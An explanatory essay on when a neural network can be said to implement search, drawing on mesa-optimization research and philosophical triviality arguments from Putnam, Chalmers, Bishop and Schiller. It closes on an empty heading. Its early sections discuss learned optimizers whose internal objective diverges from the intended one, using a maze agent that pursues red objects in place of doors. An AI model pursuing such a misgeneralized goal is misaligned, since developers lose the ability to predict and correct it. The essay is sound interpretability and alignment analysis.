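# When a Neural Network Implements a Search Algorithm

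## What does it mean to say that a network is running search?

In computer science, search is a procedure that considers candidates from a space of options, evaluates them and selects one based on the results. A chess program runs a search when it plays out possible continuations and picks the move with the best outcome. A route planner does the same when it compares ways across a city. Programmers write these procedures by hand, so the steps can be read in the code. A neural network instead gets its procedure from training, which adjusts a large collection of numbers until the network gives good answers, so there are no written steps to read. Researchers who examine those numbers sometimes report that the network has learned to run a search.

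Whether a network is running search depends partly on what happens inside it and partly on what counts as running one procedure rather than another. Philosophers argued about what counts as running a procedure, mostly in the case of brains, long before trained networks made the question a practical one.

### Networks, functions and algorithms

A network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, keeps the total if it is positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. The result is the unit's activation, which goes on to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, although their activations can be inspected. The textbook chapter *The Construction of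 Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with three inputs, four hidden units and one output, whose sign separates dogs from cats. Twenty numbers determine that network's output for any input. A large language model has billions of such numbers and more complex connections, but it still computes its output by arithmetic.

So the researcher can see every step, but a full list of multiplications explains very little. People usually want to know which algorithm the arithmetic carries out. An algorithm is a series of steps, while a function, in the mathematical sense, only fixes which output goes with which input. Two people who sort the same hand of cards into the same order compute the same function, but they use different algorithms if one slots each card into place and the other repeatedly pulls out the lowest. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of choosing the option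 with the highest expected value, which is a function. Computing the expected values and comparing them is only one way to achieve it.

Algorithms also come at different levels of detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of stochastic gradient descent, a broad recipe for training networks. Adam is a more specific version, and any implementation of Adam must also specify details such as the step size. A computer that runs Adam is therefore also running stochastic gradient descent. Similarly, two researchers who describe the same network differently may both be right, if one description is a less detailed version of the other.

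A system implements an algorithm when it really carries that algorithm out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians study without much concern for hardware, from the concrete computation that happens in laptops and perhaps in brains, and notes that the mathematical theory does not cover the link between them. To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher has to offer a mapping, which is a rule that assigns states of the network to states of the algorithm. For example, activity in a particular unit might correspond to the algorithm having scored the left-hand move as a win. A mapping is not enough, and it is hard to say what else the researcher has to offer. The question is also hard to avoid in mechanistic interpretability, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as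 studying the inner computations of networks and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

### Why it matters whether a network searches

Much of the interest in internal search goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans, strategies or similar options for those that score high on an objective function, which the system must represent explicitly. When training produces a network that fits this definition, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer to distinguish it from the training process, which is also an optimizer. Mesa-optimization is one name for this kind of search inside a network.

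Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. It is the result of a person's search among possible designs. Likewise, they say that a model that simply stores the right output for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer, however well it performs.

Whether a network runs search matters partly because it affects generalisation. A stored answer helps only with the case it answers, while a search can work out an answer to a new case. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose assumptions they call questionable. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and training can apply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Producing a network that can do x bits of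 search itself uses f(x) of those bits. Training divides the remaining bits among the N situations, so each situation gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits in total. As N grows, the share from training shrinks but x does not, because the network applies all its search to whichever situation it currently faces. Varied environments should then favour networks that search. The model leaves out the computation needed to run the search, however. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) observes that a program that searches through chess moves may be much shorter than a book of memorised openings and still take more computation to run. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can also fit only a limited number of sequential steps into a single prediction.

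Another reason has to do with goals. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to get through mazes to a door, in a training set where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will both score perfectly in training. In a maze with a blue door and other objects that are red, the first will go to the door and the second to a red object, and both will navigate as competently as before. If the network really is running a search, that search contains an objective, which someone could in principle read before the agent encounters a blue door.

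Someone might be able to replace the objective of a network's search. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes finding the network's internal concept of whatever its developers want, finding its search process, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. The plan assumes that the search takes its target as a separable input, which commenters on the post doubted. A chess engine such as Stockfish gets its speed from shortcuts that only help with winning. One commenter pointed out that if the goal were instead to collect as many pawns as possible, its table of solved endgames would be useless. To justify the plan, one would therefore need to know where the objective is located and how much of the remaining machinery depends on it, in addition to knowing that the network runs search.

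Even if a network runs a search internally, the result may not reach the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the chess network Leela Chess Zero had correct solutions to some puzzles in its middle layers, but later layers overrode them.

### A game with two moves

A game small enough to check by hand shows how a search and its imitation can coincide. A player moves left or right, an opponent picks one of two replies, and the game ends. Four bits record which of the four possible endings the player wins, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Bits l1 and l2 are for the endings after a left move, and l3 and l4 are for those after a right move. A position is one setting of the four bits, so there are sixteen positions.

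A player who expects the worst from the opponent should value each move by its worst ending. This is minimax search, and here it takes three steps:

- Compute B1 = min(l1, l2), the value of going left.
- Compute B2 = min(l3, l4), the value of going right.
- Go right if B2 > B1, and otherwise go left.

B2 exceeds B1 only if the player wins both endings on the right and loses at least one on the left. That happens in three of the sixteen positions: 0011, 0111 and 1011, with the bits written from left to right.

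Two networks play this game. The search-shaped network has two hidden units. Its left unit computes ReLU(l1 + l2 − 1). This is 1 when l1 and l2 are both 1 and 0 otherwise, so it always equals B1. The right unit computes ReLU(l3 + l4 − 1), which equals B2. The network goes right if the right unit's activation exceeds the left unit's.

The lookup network has sixteen hidden units, one for each position. Each unit has a weight of +1 for every bit that should be 1, a weight of −1 for every bit that should be 0, and a bias of one minus the number of 1s in its position. The unit for 0011, for example, computes ReLU(l3 + l4 − l1 − l2 − 1), which is 1 in that position and 0 in the other fifteen. The output connects only to the units for 0011, 0111 and 1011, and the network goes right if one of them is active. The network is a lookup table, meaning that it stores the correct output for every input.

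| Position | Search-shaped network: left unit, right unit | Lookup network: active unit | Move of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0011 | 0, 1 | the one for 0011 | right |
| 1011 | 0, 1 | the one for 1011 | right |
| 1111 | 1, 1 | the one for 1111 | left |
| 1101 | 1, 0 | the one for 1101 | left |
| 0110 | 0, 0 | the one for 0110 | left |

Both networks give the same answers in all sixteen possible positions, so further play cannot distinguish them. If one runs minimax and the other does not, the difference lies in how they compute those answers.

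The difference between the two designs matters more as the game grows. If the opponent has ten replies to each move instead of two, the search-shaped design still needs only two hidden units, while the lookup design needs 1,048,576. The search-shaped network is also easier to change. To make it pick the worse move, an engineer only has to reverse the comparison, whereas the lookup network requires disconnecting three units and connecting three others. The networks also behave differently on inputs that the rules of the game exclude. If both left endings are set to 0.9 and both right endings to 1, as though the bits were chances of winning, the search-shaped network compares 0.8 with 1 and goes right, as minimax would. The lookup network goes left because none of its three connected units is active. But with 0 for both left endings and 0.4 for both right endings, the search-shaped network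 goes left too, while minimax would go right.

Pairs like this also occur outside made-up games. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every input it will get, much as the sixteen positions do for the game. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary process and the other from ordinary training. When the researchers plotted what each hidden unit contributes, the evolved network looked close to modular, whereas in the trained one single ideas were split into scattered, redundant pieces. Changing individual weights produced sensible variations of the skull far more readily in the evolved network. The researchers also hypothesize that the same disorder holds back large models,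 but a network that draws one picture cannot do much to confirm this.

Test scores alone can't show that a large model runs search. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that of two models with identical behaviour, one may rely on features that hold up in new conditions and the other on brittle shortcuts. Both would get the same test scores, so a claim that a network runs search needs evidence about its internal computation.

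### How the claim can come out empty

Evidence from inside a network can still fail to establish anything of interest, for instance because the word "search" covers too much. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, and Evan Hubinger called optimisation notoriously difficult to define in a 2021 podcast interview with AXRP. NicholasKees and janus note that everyone accepts some examples, such as A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, while people disagree about natural selection. They suggest that, at a very high level, searches shrink a large space of possibilities to a single answer. But an image classifier also narrows an enormous range of possible pictures to one label, and hardly anyone who worries about internal optimisation is worried about that. If narrowing down is enough, nearly every network searches, and we learn nothing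 from being told that a particular one does.

The search-shaped network is a borderline case. It scores two candidates and picks the better one, which fits the plain description of search. But it never generates a candidate or decides which line to examine next, and an appendix to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a puzzle-playing network, lists a rule for choosing what to expand as one of the components a search algorithm requires. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) describes a stranger case, a network built by hand to execute A* on one fixed problem. The network constructs an explicit search tree in an external memory, which looks like search on any definition. However, its designers compiled its weights from a list of that problem's valid states and transitions, so it carries out the steps of a search without the generality that made search interesting. Whether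 to call it search depends on what one wants to predict by using the word.

The claim can also be empty because the mapping is too free. In the lookup network, four units stand for positions that begin with 11 and four for positions that end with 11, with the unit for 1111 in both groups. We could read B1 as 1 whenever a unit in the first group is active, and B2 as 1 whenever a unit in the second group is active. On this reading, the hidden layer represents the correct minimax values in all sixteen positions, and the output is always the move that minimax would choose from those values. But no part of the network compares B1 with B2, and the hidden layer matches minimax only because we chose the groups to make it match.

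Researchers use stricter tests in practice to avoid such contrived readings, but these tests have not always left only one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tried only two candidate algorithms, using a standard test that changes activations and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed with perfect scores, each at several different places in the network. Unlike Adam and stochastic gradient descent, these were rival accounts of how the network gets its answers, so they can't be reconciled as descriptions at different levels of detail. With enough freedom in the mapping, a researcher looking for search may find it whatever the network is doing. Hilary Putnam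 had already raised this worry about ordinary physical objects.

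## How can any object be said to run any program?

Putnam's argument depends on a natural idea of what it takes to run a program. Engineers build computers from transistors, and Charles Babbage designed mechanical ones. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, lists stranger proposals from other writers, such as logic gates worked by cats, mice and cheese, or a group of pigeons trained to peck out a computation. If all of these can run the same program, the material can't matter. They share a pattern, in that the physical states of each device follow one another in the way that the program's states do.

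Even an ordinary computer needs a mapping from physical states to values before anyone can say what it is computing. In *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds*, Mark Bishop (2004) points out that one common family of circuits uses 0 volts for "false" and 5 volts for "true", while the RS232 standard uses a positive voltage for "false" and a negative one for "true". Nothing about the voltages forced engineers to choose these conventions.

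### The simple mapping account

On the simple mapping account, implementation requires only a matching pattern. Philosophers usually explain the account with a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite list of unstructured states and rules for moving between them. In *The Swapping Constraint*, Schiller borrows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's example of a vending machine that sells Coke for 15 cents and accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins. Its automaton has three states, for 0, 5 and 10 cents received. Each rule gives the next state and the output for one combination of state and coin. For instance, if the machine has received 10 cents, a 10-cent coin takes it back to 0 and releases a Coke and 5 cents in change.

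A physical machine implements this automaton if some mapping links its physical states, inputs and outputs to those of the automaton, and the machine obeys every rule under that mapping. For example, if the machine is in a physical state that maps to "10 cents" and receives something that maps to "10-cent coin", it must move to a state that maps to "0 cents" and release something that maps to "Coke and change".

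The mapping has to group physical states because no real machine is ever in exactly the same state twice. A machine holding 5 cents at noon differs microscopically from the same machine holding 5 cents an hour later. Philosophers write such a group as a disjunction, which is a list of states joined by "or". The account sets no limit on which states can go into a group, and Putnam's argument depends on little else.

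### Putnam's rock

Putnam was the first to put the theory of mental representation into computational terms, as Bishop and Nasuto recount in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026). By 1988 he had turned against the idea. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, he set out to prove that every ordinary open system, meaning any object exposed to outside influences, implements every finite-state automaton. If that is true, and running the right program is enough to have a mind, then a rock has a mind.

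He started with automata that take no input, so that each state has one fixed successor. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof using Putnam's own case, an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven one-minute intervals, from 12:00 to 12:07, it should go through the sequence ABABABA. The rock matches it as follows:

1. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam's reason is that electromagnetic and gravitational signals from natural clocks keep changing it.
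2. Let s1 be the group of all total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the group for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, the groups do not overlap.
3. Define a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. Map a to A and b to B.

The rock goes through abababa, so under this mapping it goes through ABABABA. The same method works for any other automaton without input. For one that cycles through three states, C, D and E, we only need to regroup the rock's states, so that C corresponds to "s1 or s4 or s7".

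| Minute beginning | State of the rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | C |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | D |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | E |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | C |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | D |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | E |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | C |

The idea predates Putnam's proof. In *Computation, implementation, cognition*, Shagrir mentions a 1970s version, usually credited to Ian Hinckfuss, in which a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a person.

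Searle made a similar claim without giving a construction. He said the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. He thought a stricter definition of computation, one that included the causal relations among program states, could probably block this result. His deeper objection was that nothing counts as a 0 or a 1 until somebody treats it that way.

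Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as a real state of the rock. Putnam made up this list for his argument, but "5 cents received" is also a very long disjunction when we spell it out in terms of atoms.

### What the rock would have done otherwise

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam matched the rock to a single run of the automaton. An automaton's rules specify what would happen in each state, however the system reached it. Chalmers calls such rules strong conditionals, and he finds that the rock breaks them in two ways.

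Even the transitions that did occur were unreliable. The rock went from a to b at 12:01, but it is an open system, and with slightly different weather it might have ended up in a state outside both groups. Putnam argued that the first state determined the second, because an omniscient being who knew the rock's state and the outside influences on it could work out what followed. Chalmers replies that this being would also need to know the influences during the following minute. Those influences could have been different, so the being cannot take them as given.

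The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the transitions the automaton could have made but didn't. Suppose the automaton also has rules that take C to D and D back to C. If it starts in A, it never reaches C or D, so Putnam's mapping assigns no physical states to them, and we have no reason to think the rock would follow those rules if it were in a state corresponding to C or D. Chalmers compares the rock to a wind-up toy or a videotape of someone's life, which goes through the right sequence but could not have gone through any other.

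Putnam objected to relying on claims about what would have happened. On a standard analysis, such claims depend on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, and he considered that similarity too vague to help. Chalmers answers that his requirement doesn't involve comparing worlds. It is only that the connection between states be lawful, so that the system goes from state a to state b in all or most situations in which it is in a. Gravity, for example, would not be considered a law if it worked only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, due to unusual conditions.

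Searle's wall almost certainly fails the same requirement. This also answers part of his complaint about observers, since people can choose a mapping but not whether the object obeys the rules under it. More than one mapping may pass, however. Shagrir describes an electrical gate with two inputs. It emits more than 5 volts if both inputs exceed 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If 1 means "more than 5 volts", the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 1 means "more than 2.5 volts", the same gate computes OR. Both descriptions hold for every input, so the gate implements two functions, though far from every possible function.

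### Clocks, dials and records

Chalmers repairs the gaps he found in Putnam's argument. He adds a clock, which goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, to make the transitions reliable. He also adds a dial to supply the missing states. The dial, which could be marks on a rock, has many possible settings and stays wherever someone puts it.

We write (2, 1) for the system's state at the second tick of the clock with the dial at 1. For the automaton with the extra rules, we map (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) to A, B and A, and (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2) to C, D and C. The dial may have stood at 1 all along, but if someone had set it to 2, the system would have passed through states that map to C, D and C, as the rules require. Since the dial can have as many settings as we like, a system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Strictly, the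 clock must never stop, or its last state will have no successor.

This result does not worry Chalmers, because automata without input have hardly any structure. They follow a single path from each starting state, and that path ends in a loop. Interesting programs branch depending on the input they receive.

Putnam gave up the claim about rocks for automata that have inputs and outputs. He accepted that we can't map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states, so a system implements the vending machine only if it takes coins and releases drinks. He claimed instead that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements the automaton, whatever goes on inside it. Functionalism, the view that a mind consists in the right internal organisation, would then amount to behaviourism, the view that it consists in the right behaviour.

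This narrower claim has the same flaw as the original. Putnam's construction is guaranteed to work only for the inputs the system actually received. We can't always extend the groups to cover other inputs, because two different histories may leave the system in the same physical state when the automaton should be in two different states, and no mapping can be right for both.

Chalmers fills this gap by adding an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. Each history then has its own physical state, which we can map to the state the automaton would have reached. A dial accounts for any states that no history leads to. Every system with a dial and an input memory therefore implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour, and all the strong conditionals hold.

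A vending machine could work without keeping a running total. It could record every coin and look up the whole list in a table that gives the output. The records "5, 5" and "10" are different physical states, but we can map both to "10 cents received". Under this mapping, the machine obeys every rule of the three-state automaton, even for coins that nobody inserts, so it counts as keeping a total. Schiller sorts fifteen physical states, one for each history of up to three coins, into three groups this way. He also describes Godfrey-Smith's version, in which the record is a bucket of water. Each coin dropped into the bucket leaves the water in a new state, and a device at the surface converts the ripples into the right output. But someone has to build that device to separate the ripples that should produce a Coke from all the others, and making that distinction is most of what a vending machine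 has to do.

Chalmers gives an example that is harder to accept. One machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another does an exhaustive calculation to determine whether the number is prime, but outputs zero at every step and at the end, whatever the result. The two machines behave identically, so the first, once it has a dial and an input memory, implements the second. A device that only prints zeros and keeps a list of its inputs would therefore be testing numbers for primality. Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive and adds that "it seems that we are stuck with it".

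A rule that disqualifies the list because it has no effect on the output may also disqualify the genuine primality tester, since that machine prints zero whatever its calculation finds. Chalmers left open the possibility of such a rule and moved to combinatorial state automata, whose states have separate parts.

### Is a single run enough?

All of this assumes that Chalmers was right to demand more than one run. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues that he was wrong. Bishop begins with a machine described by Alan Turing, a wheel that turns 120 degrees every second unless a brake holds it. The wheel lights a lamp in one of its three positions. Its next position depends on the brake, but if we know that the brake will stay off for the next six seconds, only one path remains from any starting position. The wheel then behaves like an automaton without input, and a simple counter,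 such as a car's mileage counter, can match it by Putnam's method.

Bishop generalises this to any program. Once we fix the input, the program follows a single path through its branches, which he calls the execution trace. He therefore claims only that every open system implements the trace of a given program on a given input over a limited time, and argues that a trace is enough for his purpose.

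Bishop's argument concerns consciousness. Suppose a robot has a vivid experience of a red square because of the program it runs. At each branch point, an engineer deletes the path the robot doesn't take, until only one path is left. The robot goes through the same states at every stage. Bishop finds it implausible that its experience could fade or vanish because someone removed steps it was never going to execute, so the stripped robot must have the same experience as the original. But a rock can go through a matching sequence of states, so the rock must have the experience too. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that no program produces experience merely by running.

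Ron Chrisley rejected the argument in a 2006 talk, *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, but Bishop and Nasuto still defend it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees with Chalmers and argues that triviality arguments defeat only accounts that assign labels to states. Even with the right labels, a rock does not respond lawfully when someone changes one of the variables. Each deletion also alters the robot physically, even if the alteration makes no difference on this run, and it is hard to say whether experience could depend on such an alteration.

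For search, though, we don't have to answer it. In his 2004 paper, Bishop discusses an objection from the computer scientist Peter Fletcher. Fletcher said that an automaton that gets one string right does not thereby recognise strings of a language, since that depends on what it would have done with other strings. Bishop replied that recognising a string is a functional property, unlike having an experience. He conceded that if recognition requires the right answer in all contingencies, then a system must implement the full branching structure to recognise a string.

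Search, like recognition, depends partly on what would have happened in other cases. If a procedure selects an option based on the result of an evaluation, it would have selected a different option had the result been different. Otherwise, the evaluation plays no part in the selection.

We can check this by doing to the search-shaped network what Bishop does to the robot. In position 0011, its left unit has an activation of 0 and its right unit an activation of 1, so it goes right. If we replace the left unit with a constant 0, every activation in this run stays the same. The network also makes the minimax move in every other position except 1111, where it now goes right instead of left because the value of the left move can no longer affect its choice. If we also replace the right unit with a constant 1, the run on 0011 is still unchanged, but the network now goes right in every position,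 which is correct in only three of the sixteen. If a trace were enough to show that a network runs a program, this network would be running minimax on 0011 just as much as the original. But it evaluates nothing, and anyone who used that description to predict its moves would be wrong in thirteen positions.

A related objection to Bishop is that we can write down the mapping only after we know what the run will be. He answers that a deterministic robot will repeat itself if it gets the same input again, so the mapping is then available in advance. That is true, but in the two-move game it would help only with positions that have already come up. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) observes that someone who knew the mapping could in principle attach a monitor to a rock and display a program's correct output. But they would first have to run the program on something else to find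 the mapping. The same paper attributes the general usefulness of computers to their reliability in cases that did not arise.

### Rocks and networks in the two-move game

A rock can match a single run of minimax. If we group the rock's states over three minutes and label the groups "B1 is 0", "B2 is 1" and "go right", then under those labels the rock has played position 0011. But a network's designers fixed its inputs and outputs before anyone tried to interpret it. A rock takes no positions as input and outputs no moves, so it does not implement minimax, even with a clock and a dial added.

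The lookup network does qualify. We can write minimax as an automaton with a starting state and four further states, one for each combination of B1 and B2. A position takes the automaton from the start to one of those four states. The automaton then outputs "right" if B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, and "left" otherwise. The lookup network's hidden layer is an input memory, because each position activates a different unit. We can map these units to the four states the same way we earlier read B1 and B2 from groups of units. Nine units map to the state where both values are 0, three to each state where only one value is 1, and the unit for 1111 to the state where both are 1. We don't need a dial, because at least one position leads to each of the four states.

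This mapping satisfies the strong conditionals, because the network will enter a state in the correct group and make the correct move whichever of the sixteen positions we present. The network therefore implements minimax on the simple mapping account, even if we add Chalmers's requirement about transitions that don't occur on a given run.

The lookup network also implements procedures that are not minimax. For example, a player could first check the two endings on the right and go left if either is a loss. If both are wins, the player checks the endings on the left, goes right if either is a loss, and otherwise goes left. These rules produce the same sixteen moves as minimax without assigning a value to any move. We can map the same hidden units to the possible findings of these checks, and again every conditional holds. So knowing that the lookup network implements minimax in this sense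 tells us only that it makes the moves minimax would.

In *Online Papers*, a page that summarises his work, Godfrey-Smith says functionalism is under threat because a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour. Interpretability researchers can ignore the first possibility, because they study systems whose inputs and outputs are settled and can run them on as many inputs as they like. The second is a problem for them. Many networks carry enough information in their early layers to reconstruct their input, and a language model has the text so far available at each step, so the design of such systems already includes something very like an input memory.

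Suppose a researcher trains a second program to read B1 and B2 from a network's activations, and it succeeds in all sixteen positions. If there is no limit on how complicated that program can be, its success proves only that the activations still encode the position. B1 and B2 can be computed from the position, so the second program may be computing them itself. More tests wouldn't help, because the program has already been tested on every possible position.

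The input-memory result relies on treating each state of the automaton as having no parts. People who say that a network searches usually mean, more specifically, that one part holds the value of the left move, another holds the value of the right move, and a later part compares them. In the lookup network, a single active unit has to stand for both values. Philosophers have generally presumed that stricter demands of this kind would end triviality arguments, according to Geiger and colleagues, who nevertheless find "an even stronger triviality argument" in a 2025 theorem about neural networks.

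## Does requiring the right causal structure rule out false cases?

Chalmers responded to the input-memory result by proposing the combinatorial state automaton, in which each state is a list of values and each item on the list has its own rule. This suits systems with many interacting parts, such as a Turing machine with its tape squares or a brain with its neurons.

### States with parts

Each item can take a finite number of values. Its rule gives its next value based on the current list and the inputs, and often only a few neighbouring items matter. According to Chalmers, a physical system implements such an automaton if it meets three conditions:

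- The system divides into parts, one for each item on the list, and each part occupies its own physical region.
- A mapping links the states of each part to the values of its item, and links the system's inputs and outputs to those of the automaton.
- For every combination of values and inputs, being in that combination would cause the system to enter the right next state and produce the right output, even if the combination never comes up.

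Adding parts to an automaton makes it harder for a physical system to qualify as an implementation. It doesn't make the automaton more powerful, because an unstructured automaton can simulate any finite combinatorial one.

In the two-move game, the list is [B1, B2], and the rules are the three steps of minimax. The search-shaped network meets all three conditions, with its left unit as the region for B1 and its right unit as the region for B2. Each unit responds correctly to the endings on its own side, whatever the endings on the other side are. If we set the two units by hand to any of the four combinations of 0 and 1, the network makes the move that minimax would make from those values.

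The lookup network's hidden layer does not meet Chalmers's conditions. They rule out overlapping regions, but the groups of units from which we earlier read B1 and B2 share the unit for 1111. No other division of the sixteen units works either. Suppose some units form a region for B1 and others form a region for B2. Only one unit is active at a time, so at least one region is always silent. A silent region is always in the same state, so it can stand for only one value. In every position, then, either B1 or B2 must have the value that silence stands for in its region. But all four combinations of B1 and B2 occur in the game, so in some position neither does. If silence stands for 0 in both regions, for example, the network cannot represent 1111, where B1 and B2 are both 1.

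Chalmers shows why the rule about regions is needed. Without it, we could take any system that implements the unstructured four-state automaton, say that B1 is 1 whenever the system is in a state mapped to (1, 0) or (1, 1), and define B2 in the same way. The system would then implement the combinatorial automaton too. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes a similar point by turning lists into single numbers. If we write each state of the game as 2 to the power of B1 times 3 to the power of B2, the four lists become 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the states no longer seem to have parts even though the automaton hasn't changed.

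### Can triviality return?

Chalmers found that some false implementations still pass. Suppose an automaton has three parts. We could make each part of the physical system record the contents of all three parts along with the new input. A record of past inputs alone, like that of the vending machine that remembers every coin, would not be enough, because the next value of one part usually depends on the other two. With the fuller records, every history would leave a distinct record in every part, and we could map each record to whatever value the automaton requires.

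However, these records triple in length at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long, and the system would be larger than the known universe. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could pass in this way, although he would like a definition that also excludes impossible systems. His argument is less reassuring for a computation that ends after a few layers, because three steps make the records only 27 times as long.

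Sprevak argues that the triviality problem returns even without such growth. He picks several adjoining regions of an ordinary object. Each region is an open system, so by Putnam's construction it implements any unstructured automaton. He then treats whatever happens at the shared borders as the signals between them. Under a suitable mapping, the regions together go through the states of any combinatorial automaton.

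Sprevak says the counterfactual conditions aren't hard to add, but he doesn't explain how, and this is the weakest part of his argument. The conditions require that if one part had held a different value, its neighbours would have responded differently. A region that goes through a fixed series of states, as a clock does, wouldn't respond. A region that records everything crossing its borders would respond, but it would seem to need the growing records that Chalmers described.

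Brown's *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation* (2012) suggests a more limited result: finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations. Neither argument applies directly to networks. A network's weights determine how one unit affects another, so we can't decide afterwards what counts as a signal between two parts.

### A lookup table that passes

A small change to the lookup network produces a false case that does pass. We add a layer of four units that copy the four input bits, and connect the sixteen position units to these copies instead of to the input. The network is still a lookup table, but now the copies of l1 and l2 can be the region for B1, and the copies of l3 and l4 can be the region for B2. We map a region to 1 if both of its units are active, and to 0 otherwise.

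The regions don't overlap, and both take the correct value in every position. If we set the four copies by hand to any pattern, the position units detect the pattern and the network makes the minimax move. So the network meets all of Chalmers's conditions, even though we took the minimum when we chose the mapping and nothing in the network computes a minimum before the sixteen units look up the answer.

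Chalmers suggested two additions to his definition that might exclude cases like this. The first requires parts to be causally relevant. The copied bits meet this requirement, since changing them can change the move. The second, uniformity, requires the same mechanism to underlie a given transition each time it occurs. This looks more promising, because in the modified lookup network the transition from "B1 is 0 and B2 is 1" to "right" can go through any of three position units, whereas the search-shaped network always makes the same comparison. But Chalmers left open how to define uniformity, and it isn't obvious how much the mechanism may vary in a genuine implementation.

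Godfrey-Smith looked for a restriction on the groups of physical states instead. His bucket of water is part of a more general argument that Schiller sets out. The retina is part of what Godfrey-Smith calls a transducer layer, the interface between a system and its surroundings. He claims that if we could replace this layer, we could make any sufficiently complex object behave like an intelligent agent. As with the bucket, a suitable device could convert each physical output into the right behaviour, and we could group the object's internal states to match the agent's automaton. He gives nearly the same argument against combinatorial automata, this time applying it to the states of their parts.

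Shagrir quotes his proposed remedy, which requires the parts to be independent and the physical states grouped within a part to be similar. Whether the modified lookup network meets this requirement depends on how we measure similarity. For the copies of l1 and l2, we group the patterns 00, 01 and 10 together and leave out 11. If we count the units that differ, 01 is closer to 11 than to 10. But if we add up the activations, 01 and 10 have the same total, and a single threshold separates the group from 11.

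### The swapping constraint

Schiller proposes a test that doesn't need a general measure of similarity. Two physical states count as the same computational state only if the simple mapping assigns both to that state and we could swap them without changing how the system is organised to behave. We may not adjust the transducer layer after the swap. The idea comes from ordinary hardware, where swapping one logic gate for a sufficiently similar one leaves the computer working as before.

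According to Schiller, the bucket fails this test. The water's states after "5, 5" and after "10" both map to "10 cents received". If we swap them, later coins will produce different ripples, and Schiller says the device would need a new mapping. An anonymous reviewer objected that states that behave the same way would surely still do so after being swapped.

The reviewer seems to be right about the next coin. Suppose the water is in the "5, 5" state although only a 10-cent coin has gone in. Another 5-cent coin will make the ripple that belongs to "5, 5, 5", and the device already responds to that ripple by releasing a Coke. If the builder prepared the device only for histories of up to three coins, it will fail at the second additional coin, because that coin makes a ripple that belongs to a four-coin history and isn't in the device's table. A device with a larger table would handle more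 coins, so the bucket fails because its device has a limited range, not because the water's states are of the wrong kind.

The original lookup network passes the swapping test for the unstructured automaton. The units for 0011 and 0111 both map to the state where B1 is 0 and B2 is 1. If we present 0011 but activate the unit for 0111 instead, the network still moves right. The same holds for any two units that we map to the same state, because the output connects to all the units mapped to that state or to none of them. The modified network also passes, since exchanging 00, 01 and 10 in either pair of copies never changes the move.

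Schiller intends the constraint mainly for states within a single system. A computer made of silicon and one made of tin cans and string might run the same program, although nobody could swap their parts. Even within one system, parts may wear out, which Schiller compares to a jigsaw in which some waterlogged pieces no longer fit the others.

### What a list of parts leaves out

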